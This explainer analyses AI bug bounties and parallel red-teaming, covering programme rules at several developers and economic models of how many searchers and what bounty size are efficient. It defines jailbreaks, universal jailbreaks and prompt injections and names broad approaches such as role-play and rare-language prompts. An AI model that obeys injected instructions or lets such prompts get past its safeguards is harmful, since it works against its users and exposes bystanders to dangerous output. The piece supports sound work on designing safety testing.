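# Bug bounties and parallel red-teaming of AI models: how much independent search is socially efficient?

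## What are AI bug bounties and parallel red-teaming, and when is repeated search wasteful?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in a product. Software companies adopted the idea long before today's AI models. Google has run a bounty on its web services continuously since November 2010. Red-teaming is the wider practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its owner can fix the failure. The companies that build large AI models now rely on both. Employees, hired specialists and members of the public attack the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some report what they find.

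Many participants search in parallel, meaning at the same time and without seeing one another's attempts. Developers commonly apply a first-report rule, paying only for the first valid report of a flaw. If ten people spend a week looking for the same flaw, nine of them may earn nothing while the developer learns of only one flaw. Some of that effort is wasted, but one person may catch a flaw that another missed, and without the prize perhaps nobody would have looked.

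Researchers proposed bounties for safety flaws in AI in 2020 and again in 2023. In August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), technology companies still had no formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now each run several bounty programmes.

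### One report from start to finish

A researcher might suspect that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, will run a command its user never approved. She first checks the scope, which lists the products and flaws the company will pay for. The security policy that Anthropic posted in May 2026 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies, covers infrastructure and code but excludes phishing, denial-of-service attacks and objectionable text written by a model. She then searches for the flaw, using an account registered to her HackerOne address and attaching her handle to every request. The search may take an hour or a month, and she bears the cost herself.

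She reports each vulnerability separately, with steps to reproduce it and a working proof of concept. Anthropic commits to acknowledging each report within three business days. Its staff then triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether it is new. They may reject theoretical reports written by an automated scanner or an AI system.

The check for novelty often decides whether she earns anything. If two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays for the first report it received, provided that its staff can fully reproduce the flaw. Several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause earn a single bounty. She could well earn nothing even if no outsider reported the flaw first, because Anthropic is already working on a broad repair for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt and warns that it will probably close as duplicates any reports the repair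 would cover. If the flaw were new, she would receive a bounty and the engineers would prepare a fix. She may not tell anyone else that the flaw exists, including other researchers looking for it, until Anthropic gives written confirmation.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to count than a code flaw

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend to allow, such as reading another customer's files. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separate these flaws, which require a fix once found, from "abuse risks". An abuse risk is often inherent in a feature, so the company keeps the feature and builds protections around it.

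Jailbreaks resemble the abuse risks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks depend on the details of one question. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model then acts against the wishes of its user or developer. The victim is typically another user, whereas a jailbreaker usually works in his own session. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it accepted prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent but excluded general jailbreaks.

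An attack family is a group of attacks that exploit the same underlying weakness and that one fix might stop. A code flaw usually sits in a particular place, so these groups are fairly easy to identify in ordinary software. When an engineer adds a missing permission check, every exploit that depended on its absence stops working. Two reports are duplicates if the same change fixes both. For jailbreaks, the boundaries of a family are often a guess. Suppose one person gets a forbidden answer by wrapping the request in a short story, another by spreading it over ten messages, and a third by writing it in a rare language. The three may exploit one weakness in how the safeguard processes text, or three separate ones. The developer may not know which until it has changed the safeguard and tried all three attacks again.

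According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, the company had kept jailbreaks out of its bounty because it could not easily tell them apart under a "first reporter wins" rule, and any given model might have infinitely many. An older edition of OpenAI's security policy on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, also excluded model safety issues because they are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly. Jailbreaks differ from ordinary software bugs only in degree, though. Ordinary software can also have families of flaws, such as the one in Anthropic's warning about the permission prompt, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for some jailbreaks.

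Randomness adds another difficulty, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. Google's staff could not always tell whether a report was mistaken, whether they were testing it wrongly, or whether the behaviour appeared only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, a tester needs roughly 230 tries for a 90% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, and at that rate four tries are enough.

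The number of duplicate jailbreaks therefore depends on how duplicates are defined. Almost none will count as duplicates if their wording must be identical, but a great many could if they only need to share the same fix, and that number may change after the next update to the safeguard.

### Five ways to search from outside

Anyone who accepts the rules can join an open bounty, but the developer doesn't compensate searchers for unsuccessful searches. The developer sets the prizes but has little control over how many people participate or where they look.

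An invited bounty gives the developer more control over who searches. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) admits people by application, gives them free access to a version of the latest model with its live safeguards, and shares the set of harmful biological questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that also forbids them to reveal who the other participants are, so they search largely without knowing about one another. Anthropic used an earlier invited bounty to test a safeguard before release, offering up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak.

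Timed contests duplicate search by design, since all the entrants attack the same target at once. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from 23 April to 22 June, entrants looked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first to clear all five would win $25,000, and partial successes could earn smaller awards. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a standing private programme and doubled the reward.

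A developer that hires a testing firm, by contrast, typically pays for time whether or not the testers find anything. Because the developer bears the cost of failure, it has a reason to give different people different areas to cover. Members of the public also probe models without pay, out of curiosity or for a research paper, and sometimes post the results. Anthropic gives an email address for jailbreaks that fall outside its security bounty, and one declared purpose of its model safety programme is to bring reports of publicly available jailbreaks into one legitimate channel.

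### What developers pay for in late 2026

OpenAI has raised its payouts most visibly. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November the midpoints of OpenAI's security rewards for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. DIGIT reports a much lower maximum for OpenAI's safety bounty. Google has a dedicated AI programme, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* give its launch terms.

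| Programme | What is in scope | Top payment | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security (Pogorelec) | Code flaws in ChatGPT, Codex, the API platform and other products | $30,000 base for critical flaws; $100,000 base for exceptional ones; $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| OpenAI safety (OpenAI, DIGIT) | Prompt injection, harmful acts by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public |
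| OpenAI biology (OpenAI) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic model safety (Anthropic) | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | $35,000 for each novel jailbreak | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google AI (SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine) | Security and abuse flaws in AI products, with the highest rewards for Search, Gemini and Workspace; jailbreaks excluded | $20,000 base; $30,000 at most | Public |

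The public programmes in the table pay for flaws that resemble software bugs, while the two that pay for jailbreaks admit people by application and focus on biology. Someone who comes across a jailbreak in another field will usually have somewhere to report it but no standing offer of payment. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get past the cyber safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, along with a draft scale for grading their severity.

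Developers mostly agree on how to treat duplicate reports. Anthropic's and Google's security bounties both reward the first reporter, and OpenAI's older Bugcrowd policy promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led to a change in code or configuration. For jailbreaks, Anthropic pays only if the technique is novel. OpenAI's safety bounty also excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the developer has already found an issue privately, though they can judge whether it is widely known.

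Their rules on publication differ more. Google, which says "we buy bugs, not silence", asks for reasonable notice and time to repair the flaw, but otherwise leaves disclosure to the finder. The older OpenAI policy required secrecy until the company authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Members of Anthropic's model safety programme may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has resolved it. Later searchers therefore cannot learn from the public record which jailbreaks have already been fixed.

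### Duplicated search and duplicate reports

Google's first year of AI bounties is one of the few cases with published totals. Google received more than 140 reports, about one in six of which led a product team to act, and paid out just over $50,000. These figures are direct measurements on AI products, but they cover only submitted reports and omit the time people spent on attacks that failed.

A duplicate report is a valid report of a flaw that someone else has already reported or that the developer already knows about. A triage team can count these reports. Duplicated search is effort spent looking where others are also looking, whether or not anyone finds a flaw, and most of it leads to no report.

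A developer who measures duplicated search by counting duplicate reports can miss nearly all of it. Suppose 20 people each spend five hours on the same weak spot, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw there. On average, two succeed. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the developer can expect 0.88 first reports and 1.12 duplicates. Of the 100 hours of work, those duplicates account for fewer than six, while an average of 90 come from people who find nothing to report.

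Yet the 90 hours helped raise the chance of finding the flaw from one in ten with a lone searcher to almost nine in ten with the crowd. One person's failure is only weak evidence that the next will fail, at least when they try different things.

AI developers may be able to measure the hidden part. People can test much ordinary software on their own machines, where its maker can't see them. But a model such as Claude runs on the developer's servers, and Anthropic already requires bounty hunters to use identifiable accounts, so Anthropic could in principle count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

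### Too much search, or search in the wrong place

Socially efficient effort is the amount and direction of search that maximises the expected benefit to everyone minus all costs of searching and triage. The social value, W, is what finding a flaw is worth to everyone affected, including users and bystanders. The bounty, V, is what the finder receives, and it may differ greatly from W.

W also changes over time. Anthropic's severity scale uses Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021, as an example. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw that month, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and ranks at the bottom of the scale.

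Another searcher is worth having if he adds more expected value than he costs. In the example, if each person's five hours cost $500 and triaging a report costs $200, each searcher costs $520 on average, because one in ten sends a report. The twentieth searcher adds value only if he succeeds and the other 19 all fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, about 1.35%. He is worth his cost if W exceeds roughly $38,500. His search is therefore wasteful at a W of $20,000 and well worth its cost at $100,000, although the expected number of duplicate reports is the same in both cases.

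Where people search is a separate question from how many search, and arguments about bounties often confuse the two. Keep W at $100,000 and suppose that the model has a second weak spot, just as important and just as hard to find, where nobody is looking. The twentieth searcher on the first spot adds about $1,350 in expected value but would add $10,000 on the second. Ten people on each spot would find 1.3 flaws on average, against 0.88 if all 20 searched the first, for the same hours of work. Even with ten on each, one more searcher on either spot would add almost $3,500 at a cost of $520, so the original group of 20 was both badly placed and too small. Turning away half of them would have reduced duplicate reports but left the second flaw unfound. OpenAI's new bonus pools for people who test newly launched features influence where people search, since they pay searchers to go where fewer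 have had time to look.

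## How much independent search is efficient, and does a bounty produce it?

Suppose everyone is looking for the same flaw, so only the number of searchers matters. Each searcher spends c and independently has a small probability q of finding the flaw. Finding it once is worth W to everyone affected, and finding it again adds nothing. These assumptions are crude, but they are enough to show how a bounty can attract too many searchers or too few.

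### The efficient number of searchers

All n searchers miss the flaw with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small (e is about 2.718). The expected surplus is W times the chance that somebody finds the flaw, minus the cost of all the searching:

W(1 − e^(−qn)) − cn

Like the twentieth searcher in the earlier example, each newcomer matters only if everyone else fails, so his contribution is worth about Wq × e^(−qn), which shrinks as more people join. It pays to keep adding searchers until this contribution falls to c, and solving for n gives the efficient number:

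n = ln(Wq/c)/q

If W = 100, q = 0.1 and c = 1, with W and c in thousands of dollars, the efficient number of searchers is about 23 (22 without the approximation). These figures are illustrative and don't come from any real bounty. With 23 searchers, the flaw is found 90% of the time, so the surplus is 90 − 23 = 67. A 24th searcher would slightly reduce the remaining 10% chance of missing the flaw, but would cost 1 and add only about 0.95 in expected value.

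A more harmful flaw justifies more searchers, but not in proportion to the harm. Raising W tenfold, to 1,000, only doubles the efficient number, to 46. Greater difficulty can raise or lower the efficient number. With W at 100, reducing q to 0.05 raises it from 23 to 32, because each searcher is less likely to repeat another's success. If q falls to 0.01, even a lone searcher's expected benefit is no greater than the cost of searching, so nobody should search.

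All of these people search at the same time. If they took turns and stopped at the first success, they would always find the flaw, after ten searches on average, and the surplus would be 90. Searching in parallel therefore lowers the surplus by 23 in this example. It may still be better, because if each search takes a week, taking turns would take ten weeks on average, and attackers could use the flaw in the meantime.

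### How many people a bounty attracts

In an open bounty, people decide for themselves whether to join. Under the first-report rule the developer pays V once if anyone finds the flaw, so its expected payout is V(1 − e^(−qn)). If the searchers are all equally fast, each can expect an equal share of that payout. People keep joining until the share only just covers their cost:

V(1 − e^(−qn))/n = c

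This stopping point is generally different from the efficient one. With 23 searchers, each has about a 3.9% chance of winning the bounty but only a 1% chance of being the only one to find the flaw. The remaining 2.9% is the chance that a searcher wins a prize somebody else would otherwise have won. Such a win benefits the searcher but not society, because the developer would have learned of the flaw anyway.

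A bounty equal to the full social value of the flaw therefore attracts too many people. To stop entry at 23, the developer has to set V so that a 3.9% chance of V is worth the same as a 1% chance of W. Combining the two conditions gives the efficient bounty:

V = Wc × ln(Wq/c)/(Wq − c)

With the numbers above, this comes to about 25.6, or roughly a quarter of W. The table gives results for other bounties, again with W = 100, q = 0.1 and c = 1. A surplus finder is anyone who finds the flaw but is not the one person the developer pays.

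| Bounty | Searchers | Chance of finding the flaw | Surplus | Average number of surplus finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 9 | 58% | 50 | 0.3 |
| 25.6 | 23 | 90% | 67 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 99% | 50 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 100 | almost 100% | 0 | 9.0 |

With a bounty of 100, someone almost certainly finds the flaw, but about 100 people each spend 1 looking for it, which uses up the entire benefit. A bounty of 15 attracts too few searchers, and the flaw goes unfound more than four times in ten. The surplus is about the same as with a bounty of 50, which attracts too many.

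A bounty of 10 or less attracts nobody who searches for money. Even someone with no competitors expects to win only q × V, so V has to exceed c/q. As a rough check on a real prize, someone whose search costs $2,000 in time would need at least a 5.7% chance of success to break even on Anthropic's top payment of $35,000 for a biological jailbreak, before allowing for any rivals.

Even with the efficient number of searchers, an average of 2.3 people find the flaw, 1.4 more than the developer needs. If all of them report it, the triage team will see more duplicates than new flaws. If finding the flaw were worth only 20 to society, the efficient number of searchers would be 7, with about 0.2 surplus finders, and a surplus of 1.4 would indicate far too much search. Triage costs would lower the efficient number a little in either case.

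### When the developer bears only part of the harm

A developer has no reason to offer 100 for a flaw that costs it 100, because it gains W − V if someone finds the flaw and nothing otherwise. People join the search until their expected winnings equal their costs, so the developer's expected payout equals the total cost of searching. If the developer bore all the harm from the flaw, its expected gain would therefore equal the social surplus, and it would choose a bounty of 25.6 out of self-interest, which would make search efficient.

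Too much search must then have another cause, such as a developer setting a large bounty for publicity or searchers valuing something besides the money. If being first also brings recognition worth 10 to the finder, a bounty of 25.6 attracts about 34 people instead of 23.

Too little search has a more obvious cause, which is that the developer usually bears only part of the harm. Suppose finding the flaw is still worth 100 to society but only 20 to the developer. Replacing W with 20 in the formula gives the developer's best bounty, about 13.9. It attracts about 7 searchers, who together find the flaw half the time. The social surplus is 43, compared with 67 at the efficient level.

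Raising the bounty to 25.6 would increase the surplus by 24. But the developer would go from gaining 3 to losing 5, while users and bystanders, who pay nothing towards the bounty, would gain 32. This problem could be serious for biological jailbreaks, because most of the people a misused model might harm have no dealings with its developer.

Search is therefore excessive if the bounty V is higher than Wc × ln(Wq/c)/(Wq − c), and insufficient if it is lower. This threshold rises with W, so a developer that values the flaw at less than W and sets the bounty in its own interest always pays too little in this model.

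However, a bounty far below W isn't necessarily too low. When W is 1,000, the efficient bounty is about 46.5, less than 5% of W. OpenAI's $50,000 prize for a universal jailbreak in biology may therefore attract enough people even if it is small compared with the harm such a jailbreak could do. To judge whether it does, one would also need to know what a search costs and how often it succeeds.

### Searchers with different costs

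Searching costs some people more than others. A specialist may already have the tools and a list of attacks to try, while a newcomer starts from nothing. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) analyses a contest in which each person knows their own cost but not anyone else's. An organiser invites n people, and each decides whether to search. Each searcher independently succeeds with probability q, and the organiser gives the prize to one of the finders at random, much as a first-report rule would if they were all equally fast.

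Each person searches if his cost is below a threshold. Someone at the threshold expects to win just enough to cover his cost. His chance of winning equals the chance that anyone finds the flaw, divided by the expected number of searchers, as in the free-entry condition above. A larger prize or a flaw that is easier to find raises the threshold, so people with higher costs join. Inviting more people lowers the threshold, because everyone expects more competition.

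For this reason, even an unlimited crowd may miss the flaw. As more people are invited, the threshold falls towards the lowest cost that anyone has. If that cost is above zero, the expected number of people who search levels off. In one example from Gersbach and colleagues, costs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25, the prize is 1, and each searcher has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. The chance that someone finds it is 48% with 10 invitees, 74% with 100 and 79% with 2,000. It can never reach 80%, because the expected number of searchers levels off at just over three. A larger prize would raise that limit.

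The limit disappears if some people will search without a reward. When search costs start at zero, 100 invitees in a similar example find the flaw more than 99% of the time, and the organiser's best prize shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. Members of the public who try to jailbreak chatbots out of curiosity may be such searchers. But they can replace a bounty only if they report what they find and are curious enough to pursue the hardest attacks.

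Inviting more people can even reduce the chance of success. Gersbach and colleagues give an example in which most people's costs are close to 1, the prize is also 1, and anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw. The probability of finding the flaw is 0.311 with two invitees but only 0.292 with four. The cost below which an invitee searches falls only slightly, from 0.915 to 0.883. But so many people have costs near the top of the range that each invitee's chance of searching drops from 17% to 8%, and the expected number of searchers falls even with twice as many invitees.

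This example depends on the flaw being easy to find. When q is low, rivals are less of a threat to one another, and Gersbach and colleagues prove that below some value of q, more invitations always raise the chance of success. Under their condition, that value is about 0.09 when costs are bunched as tightly as in the example, and about 0.7 when costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The drop in the example is also small, and the chance starts rising again with the fifth invitee. The result is a reason for care when a developer invites a handful of specialists to look for an easy flaw, but it gives little support for keeping people out of a search for rare universal jailbreaks.

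Hiring a tester can discourage outsiders in the same way. In the model, a hired expert always searches and competes for the prize on equal terms. If an organiser adds an expert with an 11% chance of success to the two invitees in the example, the outsiders become less willing to search, and the chance that anyone finds the flaw falls from 31.1% to 29.2%. An expert who was capable enough would more than make up for the outsiders' reduced search.

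Differences in searchers' costs also give a developer a reason to pay too little, even if it bears all the harm. The prize has to be high enough to attract the last searcher, so those with lower costs expect a profit. That profit is an expense for the developer but only a transfer for society. Suppose ten people are invited, their costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each searcher succeeds half the time, and finding the flaw is worth 1 both to the developer and to society. The equations in *Crowdsearch* give a best prize for the developer of 0.36, at which the flaw is found 50% of the time. A prize of 0.60 would maximise the social surplus and raise the success rate to 65%. The gap closes as the crowd grows, because almost everyone who still searches has a cost close to the minimum. This kind of underpayment is therefore more likely in small, invited bounties than in large, open ones.

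### When competition uses up the prize

Economists studied competition for a single prize long before anyone applied it to software flaws. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) analyses firms racing for an invention. Each firm pays for research that shortens its expected time to success, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. With more rivals, each firm spends less, but the first success still tends to come sooner.

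Loury found that firms competing for an invention spend more on research than would be best for them jointly, because each firm gains partly by lowering its rivals' chances of winning, which benefits nobody else. Too many firms also enter, and if research needs some minimum scale to be productive, they keep entering until no profit remains. The analysis assumes that the invention is worth as much to the winner as to society. It therefore corresponds to the last row of the table, where the bounty equals the full social value and search costs use up all of it. An inventor with a patent may receive close to the full social value, but a bounty hunter receives whatever the developer chooses to pay, which may be far less than finding the flaw is worth.

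Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that the same problem arises in ordinary markets. A new firm pays a set-up cost and then wins some of its customers from existing firms, which they called the business-stealing effect. The new firm counts those sales as income, although society gains little from moving customers between sellers. If prices are above the cost of producing another unit, too many firms enter. In a simple market, seven firms enter when three would be best, thirteen when five would be best, and twenty-six when eight would be best.

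The loss is proportionally smaller than the excess in numbers. In those three markets it is about 8%, 5% and 4% of the largest benefit the market could produce. With bounties, the loss also starts small, but it grows quickly. In the table, a bounty of 50 attracts more than twice the efficient number of searchers and loses about a quarter of the surplus, while a bounty of 100 loses all of it. Mankiw and Whinston suggest taxing entry, but a developer that attracts too many searchers can more easily lower the bounty.

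Variety can reverse their result. A firm with a different kind of product benefits customers by more than it earns, and this extra benefit may outweigh the sales it takes from other firms, so that too few firms enter. Similarly, a searcher who tries methods that nobody else is using is less likely to take a prize that someone else would have won. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, confirm that business stealing leads to excessive entry under more general conditions, and find that entry is always too low when each new firm leads the others to produce more. Publishing a new way of attacking models may have that effect on other searchers, because it makes their work more productive.

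*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models a contest in which players choose whether to search and for how long. Each player pays for one attempt at a time, sees how good the result is, and decides whether to keep it or try again. After everyone has stopped, the best result wins. If attempts are unlimited, total spending on search equals the prize, however many players there are. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per attempt, two players make 50 attempts each on average, while ten players make 10 each. Players settle for a weaker result when there are more of them, so an organiser who wants the best result for the money should invite only two.

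In most bounties, by contrast, any valid report can win and the search ends once someone succeeds. The result fits a contest for the most severe jailbreak better than a race to find the first one. The result also changes when each player can make only a few attempts. Players then keep some of the prize as profit, and a larger field can be better if exceptional results are common enough. An automated tool that can try millions of prompts cheaply may be close to the unlimited case, but a specialist working for a weekend is not. Two strong automated searchers might therefore be enough where a contest among people would need many participants, but this is an inference from theory that Ozdenoren and Erkurt did not test on AI models.

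To find out how much of a real bounty is used up by competition, one would have to know what searching costs. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* estimates radio stations' costs from the number of stations in 135 US metropolitan areas, assuming that stations enter as long as it is profitable. A developer could use the same method for a contest. If 100 people enter for a prize of $25,000 and there is a one in two chance that anyone wins, each can expect about $125, so the cost to the last person who joined is probably close to that. The estimate would be too low if people also enter for fun or recognition.

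### Shared blind spots, several flaws and cautious searchers

The model assumes that searchers succeed or fail independently. In practice, they may use the same tools or copy the same published attacks. Suppose that half the time none of their methods can find the flaw, and that otherwise each searcher finds it with probability 0.2. A lone searcher still succeeds one time in ten. But the efficient number of searchers is now about 12, half the earlier figure, and together they find the flaw only 45% of the time. Doubling their number would raise that to just under 50%.

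The efficient bounty stays at 25.6 in this case. Searchers who understand that they share a blind spot will expect more competition when the flaw is within reach, and only about 12 will join. If they overlook the blind spot, 23 will join, and the second half of them will add almost nothing. The developer would do better to find someone with a different method than to attract more people with the same one.

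A real AI model may also have several flaws, or none that anyone can find. Gersbach and colleagues extend their model to an uncertain number of flaws, which changes the efficient bounty in the basic example considerably. If there is only an even chance that the flaw exists, about 16 people should search instead of 23, but attracting them takes a bounty of 40 because half the time there is nothing to win. If there are three equally serious flaws and one search covers all of them, 34 people should search, and a bounty of 11.7 per flaw is enough to attract them.

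A fixed bounty can therefore become too small as the developer repairs its model. With three flaws to find, a bounty of 11.7 attracts 34 people, which is the efficient number. After the developer has fixed two of the flaws, the same bounty attracts only about three people, although 23 would be efficient. The developer might then take the lack of new reports as proof that the model is secure, when the main reason for it is that the bounty no longer pays for the search. Raising the bounty as flaws become scarcer would avoid this, provided the remaining ones are still worth finding.

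The assumption about risk may matter more than either of these. The model treats people as risk-neutral, so they value a 3.9% chance of winning 25.6 as much as a certain payment of 1. Most people would prefer the certain payment. A standard way to represent this caution is to assume that losing a given percentage of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. Under that assumption, about 17 searchers would join if each had savings of 50, instead of 23. With savings of 10, about five would join.

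To bring the number back to 23 in that poorer group, the developer would have to offer about 124, more than the flaw is worth to everyone combined. Paying people for their time would cost less, because the developer is better able to bear the risk of an unsuccessful search. Some people may instead enter too readily. Gersbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people entered contests of this kind more often than the theory predicts. Experienced bounty hunters can also spread the risk over many searches. Someone who joined 50 searches like this one in a year could expect to win about two, but would still have roughly one chance in seven of winning none.

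## Why do independent searchers look in the same places?

Even if a bounty attracts the right number of people, they may concentrate on one kind of attack and neglect another. Suppose the number of searchers is fixed and only where they look can change. The aim is to maximise coverage, the share of existing flaws, weighted by importance, that at least one searcher finds. With a single flaw, coverage is the chance that somebody finds it.

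### Two searchers and two attack families

Suppose a model has one flaw, which everyone thinks is open to either role-play prompts, with probability 0.7, or prompts in rare languages, with probability 0.3. Two searchers each have time to try one kind of prompt, and will find the flaw if they choose the right kind. The prize goes to the first to report it. If both find it, each is equally likely to be first, so each gets half the prize on average.

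If both searchers try role-play, each can expect 0.7/2 = 0.35 of the prize. A searcher who switched to rare languages would be alone there but could expect only 0.30, so both stay with role-play and coverage is 0.7. If they split up, one of them would certainly find the flaw. Switching would reduce one searcher's expected winnings by 0.05 and double the other's.

If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.4, sharing role-play is worth 0.30 to each searcher, and having rare languages to oneself is worth 0.40. Splitting up is an equilibrium because neither searcher would gain by switching. But each would prefer to have role-play, and two strangers have no way to agree on who gets it. If both choose at random with the same odds, in equilibrium each picks role-play 80% of the time, because both families are then worth 0.36 to each searcher. Both pick role-play 64% of the time, and coverage is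 0.72, compared with 0.75 if each had tossed a fair coin.

Searchers sometimes do better by crowding into the likelier family. In the earlier example, the flaw is in the role-play family with probability 0.7 and in the other family with probability 0.3. If each searcher has only an even chance of spotting the flaw when he looks in the right family, two people who both try role-play find it with probability 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, while two who split up find it with probability 0.5. The second searcher adds 0.175 to the chance of success by trying role-play, but only 0.15 by trying the other family.

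With more people, crowding becomes wasteful even when the flaw is hard to find. If 20 searchers each have a one-in-ten chance of success in the right family, coverage is highest, at 0.68, when 14 try role-play and six try rare languages. Acting independently, all 20 try role-play, and coverage is 0.61. Each expects 3.07% of the prize there, compared with 3.00% as the only person trying rare languages. Rivals rarely succeed, so they reduce a searcher's expected share only a little. When search is certain to succeed, rivals reduce it more, and a third searcher in the original example would choose rare languages, expecting 30% of the prize instead of 23%.

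### When selfish searchers can spread out efficiently

Real searchers know different things. One may have spent a year on rare languages, while another has read every published role-play attack. Bavly, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information*, analyse the search for a prize that lies in one of several places. Each searcher has a private clue that rules out some places, and all choose at the same time where to search among the rest. A searcher's reward may shrink if others also find the prize, but society gains the same amount however many find it.

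They prove that selfish searchers can do as well as any plan based on the same scattered information, provided two conditions hold among the places each searcher still considers possible:

- The searcher ranks the places as society does, by the chance that the prize is there multiplied by the value of finding it.
- He would rather search any of them alone than share another with someone else, or than leave some of his time unused.

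The proof starts from the best possible assignment of searchers to places. Searchers then move, one at a time, whenever they would be better off elsewhere. A searcher who leaves a shared place does not reduce coverage. A searcher who is alone will move only to an empty place, because he prefers any place alone to a shared one. The new place is worth at least as much to society as the old one, because he ranks places as society does. So no move makes society worse off. Bavly and colleagues also show that some sequence of these moves ends, at which point nobody wants to move and the assignment is still the best possible.

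The example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 violates the condition about searching alone, because sharing role-play is worth 0.35 and having rare languages to oneself is worth only 0.30. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the condition holds. The threshold is a probability of two-thirds for the likelier family, although a developer could change it by changing how it pays searchers.

Even a lone searcher may look for the wrong kind of flaw if his ranking differs from society's. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the flaw is spectacular, worth 2 to society and 4 to its finder because it will make him famous. Otherwise it is dull and worth 1 to both. If he can look for only one kind, he will look for the spectacular flaw, since its expected value to him is 1, compared with 0.75 for the dull one. Society would be better off if he looked for the dull flaw, because the spectacular one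 has an expected social value of only 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the dull one.

The theorem guarantees that an efficient equilibrium exists, but searchers may settle on a different one. Bavly and colleagues give an example that meets both conditions, in which one equilibrium always finds the prize and another finds it only three-quarters of the time. In another of their examples, success depends on whether the searchers move at the same time. Three places have probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32%, and one of two searchers knows whether the prize is in the most likely place. If they search simultaneously, the informed searcher can take that place when the prize is there, and the two can cover the other places when it isn't, so they always find it. If the uninformed searcher goes first, he tries the most likely place, one of the other places goes unsearched, and they succeed 68% of the time.

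Bavly and colleagues' main result also leaves search costs out of society's payoff, although the searchers still bear them, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether too many people are searching. Once the researchers count the costs, they need further conditions. For example, each place must be worth the cost of searching it, and there must be enough places for nobody to overlap. If two people have only one place to search, at a cost of 0.1 each for a prize of 1, both will search it although one would be enough.

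### How shared information can reduce coverage

If the two searchers have no idea which family contains the flaw and each chooses at random, coverage is 0.75. A published hint that is right 60% of the time lowers coverage to 0.72, as in the example above. In general, a hint that is right with probability p gives coverage of 3p(1 − p) when p is between one-half and two-thirds. Coverage falls to 0.67 when p reaches two-thirds, because both searchers then always follow the hint. Above two-thirds, coverage equals p, so the hint raises coverage above 0.75 only if it is right more than 75% of the time. A blog post about last month's jailbreak or a developer's list of known issues could be such a hint.

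Khovanskaya and Sonin (2007), in *Coordination, Duplication of Efforts, and the Role of Public Information in R&D*, describe the same effect among people looking for treasure in a forest. Two searchers who don't know where the treasure is, and can each cover half the forest, divide it between them and always find the treasure. If they receive a public but unreliable signal that favours one end, both search the most promising part and neither searches the least promising. Each uses the information sensibly for himself, but together they are less likely to find the treasure than without the signal.

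In *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026), the information comes from the searchers themselves. One of 16 boxes contains a prize, and eight searchers can open one box each. Each searcher has a clue that names the right box 20% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 15 at random. The table compares ways they might use their clues.

| What the eight searchers do | Chance of finding the prize | Different boxes opened, on average |
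|---|---|---|
| Each follows his own clue | 83% | 6.2 |
| They pool their clues and all open the likeliest box | 38% | 1 |
| They pool their clues, then choose selfishly and split the prize | 60% | 2.7 |
| They pool their clues and a coordinator assigns the eight likeliest boxes | 86% | 8 |
| They ignore the clues and a coordinator assigns eight different boxes | 50% | 8 |

When people pool their clues, the most likely box is right 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a single clue. But if all eight people follow this recommendation, they search only one box. Even if only one person follows it instead of their own clue, coverage falls by four percentage points, because someone's clue already points to that box.

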